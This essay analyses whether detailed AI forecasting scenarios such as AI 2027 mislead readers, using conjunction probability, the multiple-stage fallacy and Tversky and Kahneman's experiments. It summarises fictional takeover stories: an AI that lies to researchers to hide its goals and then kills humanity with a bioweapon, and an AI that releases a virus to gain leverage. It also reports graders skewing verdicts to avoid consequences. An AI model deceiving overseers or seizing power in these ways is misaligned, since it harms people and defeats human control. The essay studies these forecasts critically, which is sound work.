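# Do Detailed AI Scenarios Mislead Their Readers?

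## What detailed AI scenarios are and four ways they could mislead

A detailed AI scenario is a dated, step-by-step story about how artificial intelligence and its effects might unfold, which its authors present as non-fiction. It usually includes specific months and years, amounts of money and computing power, companies with real or invented names, and points where someone has to make a decision. The best known is AI 2027, published in April 2025. Rodriguez and Cox wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance.

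Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) complain in *AI 2027* that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", and they treat concreteness as the main value of their story. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the story a work of fiction and likened its appeal to the Linda problem, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's puzzle in which many people judge a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. He argued that people love concrete, vivid scenarios and are bad at estimating probabilities from them. Both sides could be right, since working out the details might help the writers think more clearly even if it misleads their readers.

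### The essays

Detailed AI scenarios predate the current wave. For *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and so on to 2026. He posted it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that wanted a collection of such vignettes for its strategy discussions.

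Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published Situational Awareness in June 2024. He extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithms to argue that AI able to do an AI researcher's job could plausibly arrive by 2027, and he urged the US government to treat this as a national security issue. Situational Awareness is mostly argument, but a story with dates runs through it, so it is a borderline example of a detailed scenario.

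Kokotajlo joined OpenAI after his 2021 post, broke with the company in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. The group published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025 as its "best guess" about the arrival of superhuman AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people, and Alexander rewrote their text in a livelier style.

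Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) is written as a memo to investors from June 2028. The investment research firm published it on 22 February 2026, after a friend, Alap Shah, posed the question behind it. In the memo, US unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak. Fortune (2026) summarises the cause as a deflationary spiral that begins when AI displaces large numbers of white-collar workers.

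The AI Futures Project followed in July 2026 with *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the policy behind the delay is a "verified slowdown," in which each country slows its AI development and can check that the other is doing the same.

### The plot of AI 2027

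AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of the research that produces their successors. In 2025 AI agents are unreliable but useful. In 2026 China, short of chips, concentrates its computing power in a single national project. Early in 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, while OpenBrain automates first coding and then the rest of its research. Its AI develops long-term goals its makers never intended and begins to plot against them. Researchers catch it lying about work that could have exposed those goals, and the news leaks. A small group of company leaders and defence officials must then choose between pressing on and going back to a weaker model, with China only months behind. If they press on, the government deploys the AI throughout the military and the civil administration,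 the AI directs a rapid build-up of robots, and once it has enough of them it kills all humans with a bioweapon. If they go back, outside researchers help OpenBrain build a superintelligence that serves a committee of company leaders and officials. The committee strikes a bargain with China's misaligned AI and uses its power in a way that is largely good for the world.

### What each essay claims to be

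The essays look similar but were written for different purposes. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is. An illustration shows one way something could happen, and its author need not think it probable. In a planning exercise, people imagine a situation to work out how to act in it, as the US military does when it games out a war over Taiwan. A recommendation is a claim about what people should do.

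Of the five, AI 2027 is most clearly a forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues write, "Our goal is predictive accuracy", and deny that the story is a recommendation. In AI 2027's *Footnotes*, they add that they hope it does not come to pass. They also invoke the Taiwan war games, so they want some of the benefits of a planning exercise.

Kokotajlo had made a more modest claim in 2021, that he knew of no similarly detailed story that seemed clearly more plausible to him. A story can meet that standard and still be very unlikely, because there are so many possible stories, and he fully expected events to diverge from his quickly. Aschenbrenner openly mixed forecast and recommendation. He predicted that the US government would take a leading part in building advanced AI and argued that it should prepare to do so.

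The Citrini memo opens with the words "a scenario, not a prediction". Citrini Research wanted to model a "relatively underexplored" possibility and leave readers better prepared for "left tail risks", investors' term for unlikely and very bad outcomes. The memo is therefore an illustration with a planning purpose. The firm made no forecast, so a US unemployment rate of 5% in June 2028 would not be a forecasting error.

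AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement uses a similar phrase, "a recommendation, not a prediction", though the group considers its plan "plausible enough to aim for". The plan still contains forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander explains that the story stipulates that America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as the writers expect it really would. So the American president's offer of a deal is a recommendation, and China's acceptance is a forecast of its response. A critic who thinks China would refuse has a fair objection to the plan, even though it is presented as a recommendation.

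### Conjunctions, general claims and two sorts of detail

In their chapter on the middle of 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues write: "A Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) is created at the Tianwan Power Plant". The zone is meant to house a huge new data centre for DeepCent, the fictional Chinese rival of OpenBrain, along with secure homes and offices for its researchers.

That sentence is a conjunction, a claim that two or more things all happen. It is true only if China sets up a national AI zone, puts it at Tianwan, and gives the data centre to one leading company.

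A general claim is a broad statement that a scenario illustrates. AI 2027 lists eight, and the one closest to the sentence about Tianwan is that an international race toward superintelligence will lead to cutting corners on safety. Others are that companies may automate AI research by 2027 and that whoever has total control over superintelligent AI could seize total power.

A load-bearing detail is one whose failure would change the scenario's main conclusion. China's decision to concentrate its chips is a good candidate. Without it, DeepCent might trail OpenBrain by years instead of months, and the people at the branch point would have much less reason to press on. The power plant is an incidental detail, because moving the zone to another province would leave the rest of the story, including its conclusion, unchanged. AI 2027 includes such details deliberately. It says in its notes that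 it is "not at all confident" about the type of a Pentagon contract later in the same year, and that it picked one "for the sake of concreteness".

How important a detail is depends on which conclusion you are considering. China's chips matter a lot to the claim about racing but fairly little to the claim that companies may soon automate AI research, because OpenBrain could presumably do that without a close rival.

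This bears on Marcus's criticism that if any single step does not happen, "the entire scenario falls apart". He multiplies the probabilities of eight unlikely conditions and arrives at a chance close to zero. He is right that one failure is enough to make the story as written false. But he also allows that a step might only come late, which would delay everything after it. A five-year delay would make AI 2027 wrong as a forecast of 2027 but would leave most of its claims about races and misaligned AI unaffected. Other failures would undermine those claims too. If AI systems never acquire goals that conflict with their makers' intentions, the race ending loses its cause, even if the rest of the story happens on schedule.

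### Four errors

"Misleading" could mean at least four things here:

1. A reader overrates the exact story, and gives the whole chain of events more probability than it deserves.
2. A reader overrates the general claim that the story illustrates.
3. A reader neglects other futures because this one has taken up the available attention.
4. The author becomes overconfident in the course of writing.

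Overestimating the probability of the exact story is the mistake closest to the Linda problem. A conjunction cannot be more probable than any one of its parts, so a reader who thinks a Chinese AI zone at Tianwan is more likely than a Chinese AI zone anywhere has made a logical error, whatever happens later. This may also be the least harmful of the four errors, since hardly anyone has to make a decision that depends on Tianwan.

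Governments and investors do make decisions based on general claims, and the writers want to influence how likely readers think those claims are. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, hoped that AI 2027 would either make the team's timeline of three to five years "feel plausible" or get people to argue about specifics. Suppose a reader raises her estimate that companies will automate AI research within that time from 10% to 30%. This change doesn't violate the laws of probability. She may have found good reasons in the research supplements, or she may just have been caught up in the thriller. Even then, her new estimate could be more accurate if her first one was too low. To show that the story form misleads people about the general claim, a researcher would need to compare its readers with people who had read the same arguments without the story, and would also need some independent way to judge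 which group was closer to the truth.

A reader can also judge sensibly how likely a scenario is and still go wrong by preparing for nothing else. Marcus complains that AI 2027 contains "no serious analysis of alternative scenarios". Kokotajlo and colleagues did write two endings, and they announced prizes for the best rival scenarios. But the endings start from roughly the same premises and diverge only after AI has taken over AI research, so neither depicts a slower decade. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, argues that fictional AI narratives can anchor people to extreme or implausible futures and, once popular, can keep more nuanced ones from getting attention. He has novels and films in mind and does not measure the effect, so for detailed scenarios it is only a reasonable hypothesis. A scenario could also widen readers' view by adding a future they had left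 out, which was Citrini Research's stated reason for writing one.

Writing a detailed scenario could also make its author overconfident. Someone who spends months on a story, treating each year as settled before writing the next, could easily lose track of how much she has assumed. Kokotajlo reported the opposite in *What 2026 looks like*, where he said that having to invent so much made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". According to Astral Codex Ten, his median year for an intelligence explosion (the year by which he thought it as likely as not that AI would be rapidly improving AI) moved from 2027 to 2028 during the work on AI 2027, away from the date in the story he was writing. Neither fact is strong evidence, because the remark is one writer's account of himself and he may have moved the date for reasons unrelated to the writing.

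Evidence for one of these errors is not evidence for the others. One reader might give the exact story of AI 2027 a 2% chance, which is far too high, yet have an entirely reasonable view of automated AI research. Another might dismiss every name and date as invention and still come away twice as sure as before that automated research is near. An experiment of the Linda type could detect the first reader's error but would miss the second's, while a study of persuasion might do the reverse. Neither would show whether Kokotajlo is overconfident, which one can judge only by comparing his own forecasts with what happens.

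The reaction to the Citrini memo is hard to interpret for the same reason. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the market's dip that week might be the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, mocked the idea that anyone could infer the path of job losses "with significant certainty" from a hypothetical on Substack. But we can't tell from a falling share price what the sellers believed. Some may have taken the figures for June 2028 literally. Others may have come to expect more job losses in general, or stopped thinking about milder outcomes. A trader could also have sold without making any error. She might have had decent reasons to raise her estimate of a severe slump from 1% to 3% and sold a few shares in response, or she might have sold because she expected everyone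 else to.

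## How added detail changes the probability of a story

Adding a detail to a story can lower the probability that the whole story comes true, but can never raise it. By the conjunction rule, for any two claims A and B, the probability of both, P(A and B), is at most the probability of A, P(A). The two probabilities are equal only if B is certain to happen whenever A does. The rule holds regardless of how people judge conjunctions in experiments.

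The rule only compares a story with its own parts. It doesn't rank unrelated stories, so a long and careful scenario may well be more probable than a one-line prediction that every AI company will close next Tuesday. Nor can you learn from it how much probability a given detail costs. For that you need the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

P(B given A) is a conditional probability, the chance of B if A has happened. Each event added to the story multiplies the story's probability by the chance of that event given everything before it.

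Suppose a scenario contains ten details, each with a probability of 0.8 given the ones before. The chance of all ten is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.11, so someone who thinks every step is likely should still think the whole story is unlikely. Now suppose the story's conclusion depends on only three of the ten: companies automate AI research, a foreign rival stays close behind, and the AI ends up with goals its makers never intended. If these three are independent of the other seven, each keeps its probability of 0.8 when we drop the rest, and the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Adding the seven incidental details lowers the probability of the story by almost four-fifths without making its conclusion any less likely. Two readers who agree about every detail could therefore give "the scenario" probabilities of 11% and 51%, because one counts all ten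 details and the other counts only the three that matter to the conclusion.

A detail lowers a story's probability more when that part of the story could easily have gone another way. If Chinese spies already have OpenBrain's model weights, adding that DeepCent runs the stolen model lowers the probability very little. Naming the month of the theft lowers it much more, because several other months would have been about as likely.

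### Marcus's multiplication

Marcus reaches his near-zero probability for AI 2027 by supposing that the story needs eight conditions, each with a 1 in 20 chance, which he considers generous. His examples include AI becoming reliable, new ways for AI systems to reason and remember, particular political choices, machines with particular motives, and humans who don't fight back. "For simplicity", he also assumes that the conditions are independent, meaning that none makes any other more or less likely. He then multiplies the eight probabilities together and gets 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹, or about 1 in 26 billion.

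The simplification does most of the work. If each condition has a 5% chance on its own, the chance of all eight could be anything from zero (if some of them rule each other out) to 5% (if they all happen together or not at all). Here are four possibilities, which are illustrations and not estimates:

| How the eight conditions relate | Chance of all eight |
|---|---|
| Independent, 5% each | 1 in 26 billion |
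| The first at 5%; then four at 80% and three at 30%, each given those before | 1 in 1,800 |
| The first at 5%; then seven at 80%, each given those before | 1 in 95, or about 1% |
| All happen or none do | 1 in 20 |

The answer in the third row is more than 200 million times the answer in the top row. Marcus could accept the higher number without changing any of his 5% figures, because a condition can be unlikely today and still be likely once the earlier ones have been met.

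The technical conditions probably depend on one another, because in AI 2027 each AI system helps to build the next. A company that already has reliable agents doing excellent AI research is much more likely to find a better form of AI memory. The political conditions are less closely tied to the technical ones, since it is hard to predict how a president would respond to news of a brilliant coding agent. The second row is therefore a more natural guess than the third, though all of its numbers are invented.

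Marcus is right that the story as written is very improbable, though his figure is probably too low by a factor of millions. His complaint that a serious analysis would have put a probability on each long shot is also fair, but those probabilities would need to be conditional.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this kind of miscalculation the "multiple-stage fallacy". In his account, which the blogger jefftk (2016) quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, people make three mistakes when they multiply the chances of a series of steps. They judge each step's chance as it looks today instead of assuming that every earlier step has succeeded. They overlook other ways of reaching a stage. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone who lists enough steps can drive the answer toward zero.

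Yudkowsky's main example was Nate Silver, the election forecaster, who said that Donald Trump had to get through six stages to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, for an overall chance of about 2%. Trump won, but that alone doesn't show that Silver was wrong, because things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The objection to Silver's estimate, as van Gelder (2016) explains it in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, is that a candidate who has got through five stages may well have much better than even odds at the sixth.

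The same dispute arose over a 2021 report on AI risk by Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith split the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six claims and put the overall probability at roughly 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Nate Soares of MIRI objected that people who want to look reasonably uncertain will put each claim near one half. Multiplying those probabilities gives about 1 in 8 for three claims and 1 in 64 for six, whatever the topic. Soares's own estimates came to 77% with three claims and 69% with six, and he took the gap as a sign that he, too, had failed to raise the later probabilities enough. But that gap is only 8 percentage points, so most of the difference between 5% and 77% must come from real disagreement about AI.

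In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote AI 2027, similarly worried that Carlsmith's way of dividing up the risk would push readers toward estimates that were too low. According to the Alignment Newsletter, Carlsmith himself regarded the product of his six claims' probabilities as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could also happen in a way that broke one of his assumptions. But he added only a couple of percentage points for this.

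Multiplying the probabilities is still correct. One commenter in *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, jokes about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the chain rule is false. The commenter thinks the two real errors are treating optional stages as required and failing to update on the earlier stages. The post that began the discussion shows how small underestimates compound. If a claim with a true probability of 0.9 is split into 24 parts and each part is given a seemingly confident 0.95, the product is 0.29. Getting the right answer would take about 0.996 for each part. Another participant points out that anyone who won't go above 0.8 on any of ten steps will always get a low number. Likewise, the answer of 0.11 in the ten-detail example above is only as good as the reasons for each 0.8. If the writer chose 0.8 out of modesty,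 the story is more likely than 0.11 suggests.

jefftk had his own reasons to reply, because Yudkowsky had used his estimate of whether cryonics would work (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) as an "egregious" example. He answered that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and that he could see only one serious route from freezing to revival. He also defended the method in general. Businesses use it to estimate how many people will get through each step of a process, and he says it does a lot better than guessing the final rate in one go. This is a favourable case, since a business can usually measure how many people pass each step. No one has data like that on the steps to superintelligence.

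Carlsmith's reply to Soares is the most useful for judging scenarios. He thinks some arguments really are conjunctive, and that the skill is in working out how conjunctive each one is. His clearest example is the prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He considers a very specific forecast of how some technology will develop a subtler case of the same thing. Where one cause drives several steps, he recommends making that cause a premise and asking how likely it is. For AI 2027, an obvious candidate is that AI systems will greatly speed up AI research. But he doubts that one cause is behind everything. The difficulty of aligning AI (giving it the goals its makers intend) seems to him largely unrelated to when advanced AI arrives.

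By these standards, Marcus makes the first of Yudkowsky's three mistakes, though openly. He may also make the second, because his list includes "neuralese", AI 2027's term for AI reasoning in dense strings of numbers that people can't read, and a company could perhaps automate its research without it. The third mistake, avoiding extreme probabilities, doesn't apply to Marcus, who sets every probability at 5%. Counting every stage as required is correct when the target is the exact story, since that story includes every stage, but using the result to argue against the general claim is a fallacy.

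### Late or never

Marcus's two claims about a missed step, that it delays everything after it and that it sinks the whole scenario, call for different multiplications.

Each factor should be the chance that a step happens by its date when estimating the dated story, and the chance that it happens at all, or within a chosen period, when estimating the ending at any date. Suppose each of the eight conditions has a 5% chance of arriving on schedule but a 90% chance of arriving within thirty years, given the ones before. The dated story is then very unlikely, but the chance of all eight conditions arriving within thirty years is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

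Marcus seems to expect mostly a delay for some of the steps. He writes that AI 2027 almost certainly underestimates the time we have to prepare, "by years if not decades", though he can't promise that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) won't arrive within ten years. He thinks other steps, such as AI escaping human control completely, may never happen. One doubt of this second kind is enough to count against the ending in which AI kills everyone, without needing all eight factors. If there is only a 5% chance that an AI will ever want to get rid of humans, the chance that an AI gets rid of humans because it wants to is at most 5%, however likely the rest of the story is.

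A delay can also change the odds of what comes after it. If superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2028, researchers have twelve more years to work on alignment and governments have twelve more to negotiate. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, whose author speaks for himself and not for the institute, mentions that Kokotajlo is much less pessimistic about superintelligence if it comes after 2030, and the author agrees. If they are right, a step that comes late enough might prevent the catastrophe indirectly, and the thirty-year calculation above is too gloomy because it holds the later factors fixed.

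### From one story to the general claim

The probability of a general claim is the sum of the probabilities of all the detailed stories in which it is true, as long as no two of those stories can both happen. If there are 1,000 such stories, each with a probability of 1 in 2,000, then each story is very unlikely, but the general claim has a 50% chance of being true. Refuting one story would lower that chance to 49.95%.

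The improbability of AI 2027 is therefore only weak evidence against its general claims. Marcus multiplies probabilities and concludes that there is practically no chance that domesticated human-like creatures will have replaced us all within a decade. He may well be right about that outcome, which is very specific and comes from the last page of one ending. But misaligned AI could take power without keeping any such creatures, and without a company like OpenBrain.

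The same reasoning applies to reassuring futures. "AI improves slowly and life goes on much as before" is also a general claim, true in a huge number of detailed stories. If someone wrote one of them out month by month, with named companies and election results, a critic could multiply the probabilities of its details and get a number as small as Marcus's. To compare the two general claims, you would have to weigh all the stories on one side against all those on the other, and showing that a single story is improbable barely helps with that.

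### Sable and the many-routes argument

Yudkowsky and Soares use this point to defend a story in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and its second part is a story about an AI called Sable. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Sable explores many ways to gain power, then releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, which people will need the AI's help to cure.

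*Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, defends the book's choice of story. Yudkowsky and Soares begin by conceding the conjunction rule, that every detail is another chance for the story to be wrong. They say that Sable, the story's AI, takes one of many routes to the same endpoint, and that telling a hundred stories would have been more convincing, but they didn't have the space. They sketch three other openings. In one, a breakthrough in memory or learning produces a much more general AI. In another, language models stall for years until someone finds a better algorithm. In the third, there is no breakthrough, and AI spreads gradually through the economy until AI systems acting together could push humans aside.

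This reply works against complaints about incidental details. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a small example. The channel retold the story with an AI much closer to today's language models, running as many separate copies instead of a single mind, but kept the danger. If that version is as plausible as the original, it hardly matters whether the book is right about Sable's design.

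But listing many routes to an outcome isn't enough to show that they lead there. The routes have to be real possibilities, and they can't all depend on the same doubtful premise. Suppose ten routes to catastrophe all require AI to acquire goals that conflict with ours, and each would then have an independent 50% chance of working. If AI does acquire such goals, the chance that at least one route works is about 99.9%. But if there is only a 30% chance that it acquires them, the overall chance of catastrophe by these routes is just under 30%, and adding more routes with the same requirement can't raise it above 30%.

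Some steps in the argument do have many independent routes. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues this for the claim that an AI as good as humans at science and engineering would quickly outperform them. Such an AI could have an advantage in speed, mathematics or several other things, and any one might be enough. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the scenario's ending is similarly overdetermined once people defer to misaligned AIs that run everything, and the bioweapon is just the method the writers picked.

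All three alternative openings, however, need the premise about goals as much as Sable does. A review in Lawfare lists it among three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in a takeover, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. Extra routes help with the takeover question but not the alignment one. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) press the point hardest in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, arguing that the book supports its claim that AI will have alien motives with parables instead of evidence, and that the troubling behaviour we do see in AI systems, such as sycophancy, looks distinctly human. They published the essay through their own AI company, Mechanize, so they have a stake in the answer, but the objection doesn't depend on who makes it.

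Evidence about a shared premise changes the probability of every route to the outcome that depends on it. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* originally argued that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. When the reviewer republished the piece, he added a recent Anthropic experiment as counterevidence. AI models grading transcripts gave positive judgments about 74% of the time when told that a negative judgment would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, but only 3% of the time when told that a positive judgment would. The models evidently let the consequences influence their verdicts. This is some evidence that they care about outcomes, but it falls far short of showing that they want anything enough to fight for it. A result that did show this would support the book's thesis far more than additional stories about Sable would.

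Some routes can also lack a premise that the argument needs. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a mostly friendly response on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts something like the claim that everyone dies if someone builds superhuman AI "with techniques like those available today", but calls the steps from there to the book's unqualified title dubious. In the opening where language models stall, the dangerous AI comes from an algorithm that someone discovers years later, so what we know about today's techniques might not apply to it.

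Yudkowsky and Soares invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. In their experience, such stories make AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. It's a good exercise, but a critic who thinks alignment is fairly easy will write a story in which it is and see nothing unrealistic in it. They also say that the arguments in the first part of the book support their thesis, rather than the story's details. That seems right, so the many-routes reply can defend the story against nitpicking without adding much support to the thesis.

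The multiple-stage fallacy can also work in reverse. In *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum points out that someone who lists enough separate routes to an outcome, and slightly overrates each, can make anything look likely. If ten mutually exclusive routes each have a true probability of 2%, the total is 20%, but guessing 8% for each raises it to 80%. People seldom add up the probabilities. They just call the case "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several things would be enough, and leave the listener to imagine a large total. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares claims that most of the space of outcomes is full of ruin and puts the probability of ruin above 90%. Having more bad stories than good ones isn't enough to support that estimate, since a few good stories could have most of the probability.

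Requiring several conditions to hold can also make survival look unlikely. For example, Soares supposed that humanity will survive only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and the research culture is competent. If the probabilities of these conditions are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that we might survive even if not all three conditions hold.

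It matters which routes to disaster are likely, even to someone convinced that there are many. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) considers several routes to a bad outcome, partly because a measure that helps against one could make another worse. For example, restricting powerful models to governments and trusted companies might keep them away from dangerous users, but it could also concentrate power. A government that knew only that the total probability of disaster was high wouldn't know which of these risks to worry about.

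### Why the likeliest steps make an untypical story

A writer who takes the conjunction rule seriously might try to keep the story as probable as possible by choosing the most likely development at every point. Suppose that each month there is a 3% chance of a major surprise, such as a war or a stock market crash. The writer leaves surprises out of every month, because any given month will most likely pass without one. But the chance that all 36 months of a three-year story pass without one is 0.97^36, or about 33%, so the story omits something that will happen about two times in three.

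The smooth story is still the best single guess. The chance of one surprise in the fourteenth month, for example, and none in any other is only about 1%, and specifying what the surprise is would lower it further. But a single surprise could fall in any of the 36 months, so exactly one surprise is slightly more likely (37%) than none (33%). The chance of two or more is the remaining 29% or so. The future will therefore probably include at least one surprise, even though the smooth story is more probable than any other single story.

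Lifland uses the same 3% figure in the AXRP interview to explain a problem the AI 2027 team faced. They wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, but they didn't want too few crazy things to happen in it. He thinks they probably included too few and perhaps should have "sampled" more, meaning that some unlikely events would appear in the story about as often as such events really occur. The drawback, he says, is that critics can point to each one, and that exact event probably won't happen.

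MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth", but says that adding a couple of weird events would make it more realistic in its weirdness and less realistic in its particulars. Its author, who admires AI 2027, compares the scenario's step-by-step method to planning a building project. People who repeatedly imagine the most plausible next step tend to underestimate how long things take (the planning fallacy), because no particular setback seems likely. The setbacks he lists include tariffs on AI chips, a war over Taiwan and drastic regulation. Some surprises could speed AI up, but he argues that they can't do so by as much as others can slow it down.

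If so, a smooth story will tend to be early as well as uneventful. This helps explain how a year can be the most likely one for an event even though the event will probably come later. When the MIRI author wrote, forecasts on the prediction platforms Metaculus and Manifold put the most likely year (the mode) for the arrival of artificial general intelligence at around the end of 2027, but the median was 2031. He predicted that people would look back on AI 2027 and think it was too fast, and he wished the writers had warned of this more prominently.

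Lifland gives a similar account of the dates. The team thought 2027 was the modal year or close to it. When Kokotajlo's median moved later during the project, they kept the date because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work. They could easily adjust the figures for computing power, but changing the date would have affected almost everything else. So the detail made the story harder to revise as well as less probable, and its dates were not updated to match its lead author's beliefs.

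Even the most likely option can be improbable. The AI 2027 team didn't know what goals a misaligned AI would have, so they listed several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. In the story, the AI comes to value power, resources and other things useful for almost any purpose as ends in themselves. Lifland recalls giving this "maybe 10% or 20%". By the chain rule, that choice cuts the probability of the exact story to between a tenth and a fifth of what it would otherwise be. The probability of a takeover falls by much less if most of the other goals on the list would also have set the AI against its makers, and hardly at all if all of them would.

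## Experiments on the conjunction fallacy and the dispute over them

People can judge a story more probable when a detail is added, even though the detail can't make it more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems and found this error among students, doctors and professional forecasters. Most of the problems were about strangers' jobs, medical symptoms or rolls of a die. A few were short scenarios of events in the following year, and Tversky and Kahneman drew on these to warn about scenarios in general. Researchers have argued ever since about how many of the participants were really making a mistake.

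### Linda and the pull of resemblance

The Linda problem describes a 31-year-old woman who is single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. One statement was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 88 undergraduates with no background in statistics, 89% ranked the second statement as more probable than the first. So did 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school, who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics.

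Tversky and Kahneman then tried a series of "increasingly desperate" changes to get people to obey the conjunction rule. They cut the list to the two statements, and 85% of 142 students still chose the feminist bank teller. They changed the plain statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is an active feminist, and 57% still rated it less likely than the feminist bank teller. When they asked which statement students would rather bet on to win $10, 56% picked the feminist bank teller, although that bet could win only if the other did too. The lowest figure, 36%, came from 64 graduate students in the social sciences who had all taken several statistics courses.

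Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to representativeness, the degree to which a case matches a mental model such as a stereotype. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller, and people judge the probability by the resemblance. When 88 other students ranked the same statements by resemblance alone, their average rankings matched the probability rankings almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98). Resemblance doesn't obey the conjunction rule, because adding a feature can improve a match if the feature fits. When Tversky and Kahneman dropped the sketch that made "feminist" fit and described Linda only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the conjunction below its parts.

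People made this error even in subjects they knew well. Doctors ranked a patient's likely symptoms in five problems, and an average of 91% rated an untypical symptom together with a typical one as more probable than the untypical symptom alone.

### Forecasts with a cause attached

The experiment closest to a detailed AI scenario took place in July 1982, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group rated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group rated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimates (geometric means, which keep a few high guesses from dominating) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion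 and suspension together.

Tversky and Kahneman had found a smaller effect that April among 245 students in British Columbia. The students' probability estimates averaged 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% for a California earthquake that caused such a flood, although California is only part of North America and an earthquake is only one cause of floods.

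In these problems the added event is a possible cause of the outcome. There is no personality sketch, so resemblance to a stereotype can't be the whole explanation. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally ask how likely the cause is to produce the effect. A break in relations is quite likely if Russia has invaded Poland, and this high conditional probability raises their estimate that both will happen.

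Results from a problem about heart attacks support this. Of 115 students, 58% thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the problem instead combined one man's heart attack with the age of a second, unrelated man, which removed the link between age and illness, the figure dropped to 29%.

Adding a motive can also make an act seem more likely. Students read about Mr P., a businessman under police investigation, and ranked the likelihood of conclusions the police might reach. On average, they ranked "killed one of his employees" as less likely than the same killing "to prevent him from talking to the police". According to Tversky and Kahneman, an added motive tends to have this effect when it explains the act reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself, and isn't something people would have thought of immediately.

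By these standards, some details of AI 2027 should be far more persuasive than others. The theft of OpenBrain's model weights explains why China is only months behind, seems fairly likely, and probably wouldn't occur to most readers on their own. The Tianwan power plant explains very little. If the experiments are a good guide, the details most likely to inflate a reader's estimate are the ones the plot depends on, so removing incidental details wouldn't fix the problem.

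Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, or help set bounds on a probability. But they warned that using scenarios as the main way to assess probabilities "can be highly misleading". One reason was the conjunction error, and the other was that a scenario favours outcomes that come about through a chain of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over outcomes that can come about in many ways, each unlikely, such as its failure. They compared the scenario writer to a lawyer who fills in guesses about a suspect's motive, which can make the case more convincing even though they can only lower the probability that the whole account is true.

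The Citrini memo claims to be useful only in ways that Tversky and Kahneman approved of. Their warning applies more directly to AI 2027, which is meant as a forecast, but only to the extent that readers base their probabilities on the story rather than on the research published with it.

### What people mean by "probable" and "and"

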